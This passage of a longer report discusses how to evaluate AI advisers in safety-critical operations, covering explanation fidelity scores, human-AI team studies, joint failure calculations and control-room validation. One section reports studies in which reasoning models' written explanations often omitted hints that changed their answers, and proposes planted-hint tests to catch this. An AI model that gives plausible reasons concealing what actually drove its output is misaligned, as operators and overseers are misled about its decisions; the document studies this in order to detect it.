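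Neither method shows users why a recommendation makes sense in their own field. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, which draws on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, gives the example of a recommended change in medication. SHAP assigns 0.15 to kidney function and 0.12 to age, but a nurse wants to know the medical reason. The paper proposes using language models to supply that reason, in text that sometimes puts plausibility ahead of technical detail. This could help the nurse a great deal, but a plausible medical reason may have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its recommendation.

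### Four qualities and one score

A site might want several qualities in an explanation. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model used. Stability is whether the same case, or a nearly identical one, produces the same explanation each time. Completeness is the share of the influences on the output that the explanation includes. Usefulness is whether people make better decisions with it.

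An explanation can have one of these qualities and lack the others. A hypothetical screen that lists pressure, flow and temperature for every alarm is perfectly stable, even if the adviser ignores temperature. It would do very well on the consistency of SHAP's top three features, which Bellibatlu and colleagues include in their tests for clinical AI. Pathak (2026) notes in *TRACE* that LIME, by contrast, can give different reasons for the same prediction on two runs because it varies the inputs at random.

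Researchers often measure fidelity by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and watching the output change. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, did this for a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. They ranked the inputs by SHAP value, replaced the top one with values drawn at random from the training data, and recorded how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. They repeated this for the top two inputs, then three, four and five, and averaged the five drops:

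fidelity score = [(p − p₁) + (p − p₂) + (p − p₃) + (p − p₄) + (p − p₅)] / 5

Here p is the original probability, and p₁ to p₅ are the average probabilities after replacing one to five inputs. Suppose the adviser gives "blocked valve" a probability of 0.90, and two explanations list the same five readings in a different order.

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
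| Explanation B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Explanation A is better because it puts the readings that matter most at the top. But the 0.55 means little by itself. The score can't exceed the original probability, so a pass mark of 0.5 would reject every explanation of a recommendation to which the adviser assigns a probability below 0.5, and those are the recommendations operators most need to examine.

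The score can also misrepresent which reading matters. If two gauges measure the same pressure, replacing one reading may hardly change the output, because the model still receives the other. Random replacement can also create combinations that never occur, such as a hot vessel with the pressure of a cold one, and the output may change only because the input is unrealistic. Nguyen and colleagues limited each input to values found in real data, which excludes impossible values but still allows impossible combinations. They used the score only to check their explanations, and it is not reliable enough for much more than that.

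### Why nobody has agreed on a pass mark

Engineers score the adviser's diagnoses against the true causes, which they know because they staged the events. They can't score its reasons this way, because they need an attribution method to estimate which readings drove a large model's output in the first place. Every fidelity score is therefore an indirect measure, and different measures can disagree about which attribution method is best. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) examined several of these measures and found them too inconsistent to rank methods reliably.

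A minimum fidelity score would also fail the first two conditions for a justified threshold. The plant derived its joint failure limit of 0.05 from a tolerable rate of toxic releases. It can't derive a minimum fidelity score this way, because nobody knows how many releases explanations that score 0.55 would prevent compared with those that score 0.33.

Organisations can still set their own pass mark. Pathak combines three measures into one quality score. The share of the prediction that the top features account for gets 50% of the weight, agreement between SHAP and LIME gets 30%, and stability over time gets 20%. The organisation then chooses the lowest acceptable score. In Pathak's single case study, of a system that detects financial fraud, 23% of decisions fell below the pass mark, just within the limit of 25%, but 62% of decisions in the highest-risk category fell below it. Reporting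 the highest-risk decisions separately is a good idea, but the weights are still a choice, and SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong. The international technical specification ISO/IEC (2025) takes a more modest approach and describes which explanation methods suit which purposes.

Stated uncertainty is the exception, because a site can check it against what happened. If the adviser is right in about 80 of every 100 cases in which it states 80%, its confidence is well calibrated. Good calibration doesn't show that the adviser's reasons are sound, but it lets operators read a stated 80% as roughly the chance that the adviser is right.

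### How explanations came to be doubted

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested attribution methods for images, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a model's output. Many developers at the time judged these methods by eye, and a highlighted bird on a picture of a bird looks convincing. The paper replaced a trained model's learned parameters with random ones. The model could no longer recognise anything, so a valid explanation of its output should have changed drastically, but some popular methods produced almost the same picture as before. They were mostly tracing the edges of objects, which doesn't require a trained model. Some methods also hardly reacted when a model was trained on randomly shuffled labels.

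*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that different explanation methods, applied to the same trained model, often disagreed about which features mattered most. The data scientists consulted for the study had no reliable way to resolve these disagreements. A supplier could therefore pick the method that gives the most reassuring reasons.

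Even when the explanation method is fixed, explanations can differ between models that make the same prediction. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights, on each of 24 datasets. For the roughly 68% of cases in which all five models made the same prediction, the study compared their SHAP rankings in pairs, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear model.

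These disagreements affect the features people look at first. In 77% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. For defendants the models all classed as likely to reoffend, the top feature was earlier convictions in one model and age in another.

The difference arises largely because a linear model can't represent one input changing the effect of another. Its SHAP value for an input is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the input's value and its average. Suppose high pressure at the plant is dangerous only when a vent is closed. SHAP values from a linear model and a tree model may both identify the right cause, but the linear model's value for a given pressure is the same whether the vent is open or closed, while the tree model's can be higher when the vent is closed.

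Thackshanaramana regards a further experiment as the central result. Explanations from two copies of one tree model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, agreed perfectly, while those from the tree and linear models had a correlation of 0.37. But the study used default settings, under which this type of model makes no random choices in training, so the two copies were probably identical. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how much explanations vary within one type of model. Correlations between neural networks, which do start from random values, fell below 0.5 in 34% of comparisons, close to the 40% to 49% for pairs of different types.

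The study also proposes a reliability score for individual explanations, which is the average correlation between the explanations from every pair of models that made the same prediction. Thackshanaramana would report the explanation with confidence if the score was above 0.7, and would treat no single explanation as definitive if it was below 0.5. When the score came from four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time for scores above 0.7 and 34% of the time for scores below 0.5.

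Thackshanaramana acknowledges the limits of this score. It is a rule of thumb without statistical guarantees, and its cut-offs come from the same datasets used to test it. It needs several trained models, so a site with only one can't use it during operation. With LIME, the gap between tree and linear models shrinks from 0.26 to 0.08. The study covers yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, and it is not known whether the results extend to language models.

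A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways and each explanation can describe its own model correctly. But an operator may read "pressure mattered most" as a fact about the plant when it is only a fact about the adviser. The site should explain this difference in training and test the explanations again if the supplier switches to another type of model, even if every diagnosis stays the same.

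### When a language model explains itself

Written explanations are the easiest to read but probably the hardest to check. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that omitted the hint that changed the answer.

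The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When the hints were so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used them. The two results are consistent, because a model can leave a simple shortcut out of its text but can much less easily leave out a long calculation that it needs to write down. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the percentages are out of date, but the results are still a good reason to test a new model rather than assume that its explanations are honest.

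For the plant, the simple shortcut is the bigger worry. An adviser that reads the shift log might copy a supervisor's guess about a faulty gauge and then explain its diagnosis with a paragraph about pressure trends. The operator would take the diagnosis as independent confirmation of the guess. Trainers can test for this by adding a wrong guess to the log in some simulator runs and checking whether the diagnosis changes and whether the explanation mentions the log.

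Some systems use a language model only to put another model's reasons into words. The drone system had a chatbot that ran SHAP and other tools and summarised the results. A tester then has to check both whether the SHAP values reflect the detector and whether the text reflects the SHAP values. The second check is fairly easy, because the tester can compare the features and numbers in the text with the tool's output.

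### What explanations do to decisions

An explanation with perfect fidelity could still lead people to worse decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with more than 1,600 online workers, who judged whether reviews were positive or answered law-school entrance exam questions. The AI was right about 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the exam questions, roughly as often as people were. Some workers saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

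People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results beyond showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants were online workers, who have less expertise and less at stake than plant operators, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a plant. Comparing explanations with a confidence figure alone is still the right test, because reading an explanation takes operators time and the benefit should justify it.

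Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a task closer to industrial work. Their 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, reviewed 20 alerts from the drone system after the event. The researchers chose the alerts so that the AI was right on 14 and wrong on six, and so that its stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, a third also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third had the chatbot, which drew on the same evidence as the dashboard. The researchers recorded participants' decisions before and after they used the interface.

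| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but people also accepted wrong advice much more often. With the chatbot, participants who had been right at first kept their answer only 11% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. Final accuracy with the chatbot was 71%, about what participants would have achieved by accepting every verdict, since the AI was right on 70% of the alerts. With a worse AI, the same behaviour would have made their decisions less accurate.

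Participants caught the fewest errors with the chatbot, but they rated it slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness, understanding and trust. Choosing an interface by satisfaction survey would therefore have favoured the chatbot.

These percentages are rough because each group had about 19 people and there were only six wrong alerts. The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain than the difference between having explanations and having none. The researchers made the confidence figures uninformative, so the experiment didn't test whether well-calibrated figures would have helped people reject the wrong verdicts.

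### What a site can require

EASA's 2024 concept paper for aviation is a useful model because it sets 19 objectives for explainability without a minimum score for any of them. Some concern engineers and accident investigators, who need records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did. Others concern the people using the system. For each relevant output, the applicant must work out what explanation the user needs and present it clearly. The explanation must let the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. The applicant must also decide how much detail to show and when, and let users ask for more.

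One objective requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA gives no method for doing so. Its rules are still developing. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI regulations in September 2026. A site can fill the gap with a few disqualifying tests:

- After engineers randomise the model's parameters, its explanations must change substantially.
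- Replacing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest must change the output more than replacing the same number at random.
- Repeating the same case must produce the same main reasons.
- If a planted hint changes a language model's answer, the explanation must mention the hint.

The comparison with random inputs is particularly useful because the site doesn't need to invent a pass mark to see that an explanation no better than chance has failed. Passing all four tests doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, so the site should use them to reject bad explanations. If a supplier won't give access to the model's parameters, the site can ask an independent laboratory to run the first test.

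The site can also specify what each explanation must contain. EASA's objectives call for an indication of confidence and a warning when the system is operating in unsafe conditions. They also require training in what to do when a monitor shows low confidence or unfamiliar inputs. EASA suggests naming the data sources so that two pilots can check that they are relying on the same weather report.

For a high-pressure alarm at the plant, the screen could show four things:

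- how likely the adviser considers its diagnosis, and the next most likely cause
- which gauges the readings came from, and whether any have stopped reporting
- which operating limit the pressure has passed
- what the operator should do if the recommendation looks wrong

An inspector can check all of this against the plant's instruments and procedures. Most of it is true or false regardless of how the model works inside, so it is more dependable than an attribution.

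Users who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its mistakes. The plant should therefore choose the content of explanations according to the hazard and not let operators hide the uncertainty or the source of the readings. EASA's guidance on detail is weak here because it describes what users ask for. It suggests that those who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who don't may want more.

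Finally, the explanation should have to help operators with a task. The plant could run the same simulated events with two groups of similar operators, give both groups the AI's recommendation and confidence, and show only one group the explanation. Some of the recommendations must be wrong, because the goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

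The plant needs to report separately how often operators accept right recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time. With the explanation, operators accept 95% of its right recommendations instead of 85%, but reject only 40% of its wrong ones instead of 70%. The share of appropriate responses rises from 83.5% to 89.5%, even though operators follow wrong advice twice as often (60% of the time instead of 30%). Which change matters more depends on what operators do after rejecting advice, so the plant should use both rates to calculate the joint failure probability. If an explanation merely makes operators accept more advice, right or wrong, the plant could get the same effect by telling them to follow the adviser.

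### Interpretable models and well-tested opaque ones

A company could avoid the fidelity problem by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Rudin (2019) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A short list of rules is its own explanation, so process engineers can read it before the first test and notice, for example, that it ignores the vent.

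Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially for data with meaningful inputs such as temperature and pressure. In Thackshanaramana's study, the linear model averaged 79.2% accuracy and the best tree-based model 82.7%. On the drone data, a single decision tree reached 77.5% and the best model 81.1%. These gaps are modest, and more work on the simpler models might close them. But a large decision tree or a linear model with hundreds of inputs isn't really readable.

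Readable models don't guarantee that people will catch mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see exactly how the model worked were worse at noticing its large errors, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Readable models may therefore help mainly when engineers review them in advance, rather than when operators read them during an alarm.

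*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends the use of opaque systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should prefer an accurate system with strong test results to a less accurate one with a clear explanation. EASA's approach partly supports this view because it treats assurance of performance as a prerequisite for explanation. But test results support an opaque system only in conditions like those tested, and people who can't see how it reaches its outputs may not notice when those conditions have changed.

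The choice between an opaque and a readable model depends on how much testing can establish. At the illustrative plant, 59 simulator runs without a failure can support the limit of 0.05. If an opaque adviser and its operators pass this test, and the screen shows the raw readings and a well-calibrated confidence, the company can reasonably accept the adviser without a detailed account of its reasoning. If a readable model does about as well, the company should choose it because engineers can also check its rules.

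At the otherwise identical plant with no trip, the limit of 0.00005 is too low to test in practice, and a good explanation score doesn't make up for the missing evidence. Rules that engineers can review line by line are far more useful there. But an adviser relies on an operator to act on them, and the operator will sometimes misread the screen or respond too late, so the company should build the rules into an automatic trip.

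## Operator-centred measures: judging the person and the system together

An AI adviser acts only through the operator, so a plant could test the adviser's accuracy, speed and explanations separately and still not know how often operators would do the wrong thing. The plant should therefore accept or reject the operator and the adviser as a pair, with the screens, procedures and training they will have in service.

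In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) also argue that safety in aviation depends on the equipment, people, procedures and conditions around an AI system, and so is not an intrinsic property of the system. Nuclear engineers had come to a similar view of control rooms by the 1990s. In *Integrated System Validation*, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) reject the older practice of approving a complex system on the basis that each of its components is reliable, because the components and the crew can interact in ways the designers did not foresee.

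### Do people and AI catch each other's mistakes?

How many hazards a person and an AI both miss depends on whether their mistakes are independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* gives the example of a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 6% of hazards (20% × 30%). The share will be higher if the person goes along with the AI's wrong answers, which the paper calls the most dangerous case.

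Experimental results are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect size was Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

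People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. But in identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a plant can't use an AI adviser to make up for operators who are weak at diagnosis, because those operators are the least able to reject its mistakes.

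Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

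Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers from 2024 and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and without telling them the right answers, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it came from only 24 effect sizes and its interval included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have another cause. These findings are a good reason to tell operators after every exercise whether the advice was right, but they give little reason to assume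 that this will solve the problem.

Results also varied greatly between experiments. A plant can use the averages to identify what to worry about, but not to predict how well its own operators will perform with its own adviser.

### The joint failure calculation

The illustrative plant's limit of 0.05 already applies to the operator and adviser together. To estimate their joint failure probability, the plant needs three rates from its simulator: how often the adviser is wrong, how often operators accept wrong advice, and how often they mishandle correct advice, for example by rejecting it. Suppose these rates are 8%, 40% and 1%.

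Wrong advice accepted: 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032

Right advice mishandled: 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0092

Joint failure probability: 0.032 + 0.0092 = 0.041

This is within the limit. If the supplier then rewrites the explanations to be more persuasive, and operators accept 60% of the wrong advice, the first term rises to 0.048 and the total to 0.057. The pair now fails, although the system's diagnoses have not changed. With these figures, the pair passes only if operators accept no more than 51% of the wrong advice.

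A more accurate adviser can also make things worse. If the adviser is wrong only 5% of the time, but operators come to trust it so much that they accept 85% of its wrong advice, the total is 0.052 and the plant would lose its approval.

The calculation assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then acts correctly in time. This may be false, since the operator has to start the diagnosis again with less time left. If one in five of these operators fails, that adds 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.0096, raising the total from 0.041 to 0.051. The plant should therefore count every failure to act correctly after wrong advice, whether or not the operator accepted it.

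Suppose that operators without the adviser fail in 10% of the same events. If their errors were independent of the adviser's, the joint failure probability would be 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, about a fifth of the real figure. With the persuasive explanations, the operators and adviser together have a failure probability of 0.057. This is lower than for the operators alone (0.10) or the adviser alone (0.08), so the combination is worth having and would count as a success in the research literature. However, it is not safe enough for the plant because it does not meet the plant's limit.

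### Measuring what operators do

The most direct measure is the task outcome, meaning whether the operator brought the plant to a safe state in time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 with it. Task outcomes are closely related to the harm that matters, but they don't show why people succeeded, because an operator who follows every recommendation will also have excellent outcomes for as long as the AI is right.

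To measure how well operators detect wrong advice, trainers insert mistakes into some of the recommendations and record who notices them and how quickly. The score depends on which mistakes they choose. Operators can easily catch a recommendation to open a valve that is already open, but it is harder to catch one that mistakes a blocked vent for a faulty gauge. Trainers should therefore use errors the adviser made in earlier testing.

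A tester can measure appropriate reliance as a whole by recording each operator's diagnosis before and after the advice, as in the drone experiment. This separates operators whom the advice persuaded from those who already agreed with it. But committing to an answer first may make operators think harder than they would on a normal shift. If giving a diagnosis first improves results and the hazard allows time for it, the plant could make this step part of the procedure.

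Recovery is how well the operator copes when the adviser stops working. The trainer switches the adviser off during an event and times how long the operator takes to regain control. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe human actions in the control of autonomous ships were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, and a failed adviser causes both at once. The plant should also test an adviser that keeps giving plausible recommendations from a frozen sensor reading, because that failure is harder to notice than a blank screen.

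### Measuring what operators know and feel

An operator can reach the right outcome by luck or great effort and may fail next time. Testers therefore also measure situation awareness. The standard definition, which Zhang and colleagues quote, is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

The best-known method is to freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, such as which vents are closed, whether the pressure is rising and where it will be in five minutes. The tester then scores the answers against the simulator's record. This is more objective than asking people how aware they felt, but it partly tests memory, and an operator who knows where to look may not need to remember a reading. The questions can also change what they measure. O'Hara and Wachtel point out in *Validating Cognitive Support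 for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems* that a question may prompt operators to look for information they would otherwise have ignored.

The usual tool for measuring workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Testers average the six ratings, sometimes weighting them by how much each factor contributed to the workload. The questionnaire takes a few minutes and can show that a crew succeeded only by working at its limit. O'Hara and Wachtel consider this important because skilled operators often compensate for a poor design. But the ratings come from memory, and two people may rate the same workload differently.

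In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". The questionnaires are cheap to run and can detect outright hostility to a new tool. But they measure attitudes, and people don't always act on their attitudes.

Neither workload nor trust has an accepted pass mark, partly because a higher score is not always better or always worse. O'Hara and Wachtel note that operators typically do best under moderate workload, since too little bores them and too much wears them down over time. The right amount of trust depends on how good the system is. A trust score of four out of five might suit an adviser that is right 92% of the time but be dangerous for one that is right 60% of the time. As with fidelity scores, nobody can derive a limit for either measure from the tolerable rate of toxic releases.

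These scores are still useful for comparison and diagnosis. If operators miss more closed vents and report more time pressure with the adviser than they do today, the designers know what to fix.

### What a trust score leaves out

A recent survey of seafarers shows how little an average trust score can reveal. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed two sets of still images to 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. One set showed a simple encounter between ships, and the other a crowded and ambiguous one. An AI assistant recommended what to do in each. Trust scores barely differed between the two, and respondents were mildly favourable overall.

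The assistant was right every time, so the survey can't show whether anyone would have caught a mistake, and a shipping company could be wrong to read this result as stable, healthy trust. The written answers were much more informative, because they described worries that a score near the middle of the scale doesn't show. Respondents worried that faulty sensors would produce wrong advice, that officers would stop thinking for themselves, and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. The sample is small, and 100 of the 166 people who opened the survey did not finish it, so the answers are better used to decide what to test than to estimate how common these worries are.

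Watching people at work reveals things that scores and written answers miss. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed air traffic controllers in two British operations rooms and held discussions with 12 of them. The controllers use software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One said that a tool could flag so many conflicts that at least half were false, and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Another thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" and had learned where to be careful with the rest.

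Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge the "contours" of trust. Controllers trust a tool in some situations and distrust it in others, and they share what they learn with colleagues on their shift. A single overall rating on a questionnaire can't capture these differences. The study also found that different shifts use the same tools differently, so a plant that tests only its day shift may learn little about its night shift.

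The controllers' confidence also needs checking, because the study didn't count errors and so can't show how often a controller dismissed a real conflict as a false one. The plant can use both approaches by asking experienced operators where they expect the adviser to go wrong, then inserting mistakes there and elsewhere. If the operators catch the expected mistakes but miss the others, training should fill the gaps in their knowledge of the adviser.

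### How the nuclear industry tests a whole control room

The nuclear industry has a method called integrated system validation for judging crews and equipment together. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues developed it for the NRC, which planned to include it in NUREG-0711, its guide for reviewing human factors in plant designs. Real crews work through simulated events in a full replica of the control room, and the testers compare the results with criteria set beforehand.

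O'Hara and colleagues explain that the test supports a prediction about real operation only if it has four kinds of validity. The simulator, crews and events must represent the real plant. The measures must cover what matters for safety. How the testers run the exercises must not distort the results. The data must justify the conclusion.

O'Hara and Wachtel advise that the simulator must look like the real control room and respond like the real plant. The crews should be the plant's own operators, with a realistic spread of experience. Poor substitutes include engineers, instructors, volunteers, members of the design team and crews known to be good. A supplier's demonstration with its own experts would fail several of these requirements.

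The events should include several faults at once, problems that no procedure covers, tired crews, sudden changes in workload, and situations designed to provoke mistakes. Since there are usually more events than one crew can complete, the testers divide them so that each crew gets a fair mix and the easy ones don't always come first. The validation team must be independent of the designers. Where possible, neither the crew nor the people running the exercise should know the expected result, because an instructor who knows that the next recommendation is wrong may give it away with a glance.

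The measures cover whether the plant stayed within its safety limits, how long the crew took, what errors the crew made, how well it understood the situation, and how hard it had to work. The testers presume that the design is unacceptable until the evidence shows otherwise. This is the right presumption for an AI adviser, because the supplier knows more about the product than the buyer does.

The method predates modern AI, so the plant has to add tests with wrong advice. In other respects it fits the adviser well.

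### Four bases for a criterion

The nuclear method has no universal score that a control room must reach. O'Hara and Wachtel instead describe four bases on which the applicant can set a criterion. The examples in this table are for the illustrative plant.

| Basis | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement from engineering analysis | The joint failure probability is at most 0.05, and the right procedure starts within 11 minutes of the onset | Works only where someone can trace the measure to harm |
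| A benchmark system already judged acceptable | Operators answer at least as many freeze questions correctly as they do in today's control room | Today's control room may be poor |
| Norms from many earlier evaluations | NASA-TLX scores are no higher than in most comparable control rooms | Few comparable evaluations of AI advisers exist |
| Expert judgement | Senior operators agree that a crew must check a separate gauge before it acts on a diagnosis of a faulty sensor | Experts may disagree, or relax the rule after seeing the results |

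The 11 minutes come from the plant's time budget (15 minutes less 4 for the procedure), and another plant would get a different figure from the same reasoning. The other three bases also give the testers something definite to compare with, and none depends on the value holding everywhere.

O'Hara and Wachtel expect a validation to combine these bases because the measures differ in kind. The plant should set requirements for anything it can connect to a release, and pass or fail the pair on them. Benchmarks, norms and expert judgement are best for situation awareness and workload, where a poor result should lead to an investigation and a redesign. Good results on these measures shouldn't make up for a failed requirement. A crew that fails in 57 of 1,000 dangerous events is over the limit even if it feels relaxed and well informed.

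### Few crews, and crews that know they are being watched

A fair criticism of simulator tests is that a plant has too few operators for good statistics. Suppose 20 operators each face one piece of wrong advice, and eight accept it. The estimated acceptance rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. At the top of that range, the joint failure probability is 0.060, well over the limit. Assessors could learn more about these 20 operators by giving them more exercises, but would learn much less about the operators the plant will hire next year.

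O'Hara and Wachtel accept that there is often too little data for a rigorous statistical test. They would then consider how much results vary and whether the margin is big enough to predict success, and record their reasons. This relies on judgement, but it favours designs that pass comfortably. If only two of the 20 operators had accepted the wrong advice, the top of the interval would be about 32% and the joint failure probability 0.035. The pair at 0.041 has no such margin. It would complete the 59-run test without a failure only about one time in 12, and showing that it meets the limit would take thousands of runs. The company would do better to improve the screen until operators catch more mistakes.

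Operators may also be more careful when they know they are being watched, so the measured 40% may be optimistic. Long sessions with plenty of routine work reduce this effect, because few people stay unusually careful for eight hours. The plant can also compare behaviour in the simulator with its control-room records. If operators take four minutes to check advice during the test but 20 seconds on an ordinary night shift, the test result doesn't apply to the night shift. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* similarly suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

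### Rare mistakes and fading skills

A harder problem is that wrong advice has to be much more common in a test than it is in real life. If the adviser is wrong in 8% of the plant's 50 abnormal events a year, it gives wrong advice four times a year, which is on average once every five years for each of 20 operators. That is too long to wait, so the trainers might make half of the recommendations in the test wrong.

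This distorts the raw result, but the distortion is easy to correct. The pair would fail in about 20% of such exercises, and the plant can recover the 0.041 by weighting the two acceptance rates by how often the adviser is actually right and wrong. The effect on the operators is harder to remove. People who meet a mistake in every other exercise soon become suspicious. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for objects in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when targets appeared in one image in a hundred.

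If operators behave similarly, the plant's true wrong-acceptance rate could easily exceed the 51% at which the pair fails. The best remedy is to give each operator many correct recommendations before the first wrong one, and to report their response to that error separately. Of all the test results, this response is the closest to how they would respond to a real mistake after years of good advice. The method is slow because each operator supplies only one such result, but 20 of these results are more useful than 200 from people who expect to be tricked.

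Loss of skill takes months to appear, so a test before the AI is introduced can't detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates of human–AI performance don't establish how working with AI affects the skills people retain. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence from four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The seafarers feared a fall like this, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed as well.

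If operators' skills faded at the plant, they would catch fewer wrong recommendations, and those who did catch one would be less able to find the right procedure unaided. The company should therefore record how well its operators do without the adviser before installing it, and repeat the same kind of exercise every few months with the adviser switched off. If operators fall clearly below the original result, they need more practice without the adviser, and the plant can't go on using the 40% from the original test.

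## Setting limits for one place of use

The acceptance rates, timings and joint failure limit in the illustrative case are specific to one plant's operators, hazards and trip. A company that buys the same adviser for a second plant must work out which of these figures still apply. Local calibration means setting a threshold from the hazards, case mix and staff of one place of use. It is different from confidence calibration, which concerns the probabilities a model outputs. Local calibration mainly concerns where to set the threshold, which is one of the four choices behind "appropriate" accuracy under the EU AI Act.

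### Why a borrowed threshold fails

Many AI systems give each case a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. The threshold a site chooses is its operating point. The two rates that describe the result are sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that don't trigger an alert).

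Suppose two sites use the same system at the same operating point, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Each site has 10,000 cases.

| | One case in ten is real | One case in a hundred is real |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,000 | 100 |
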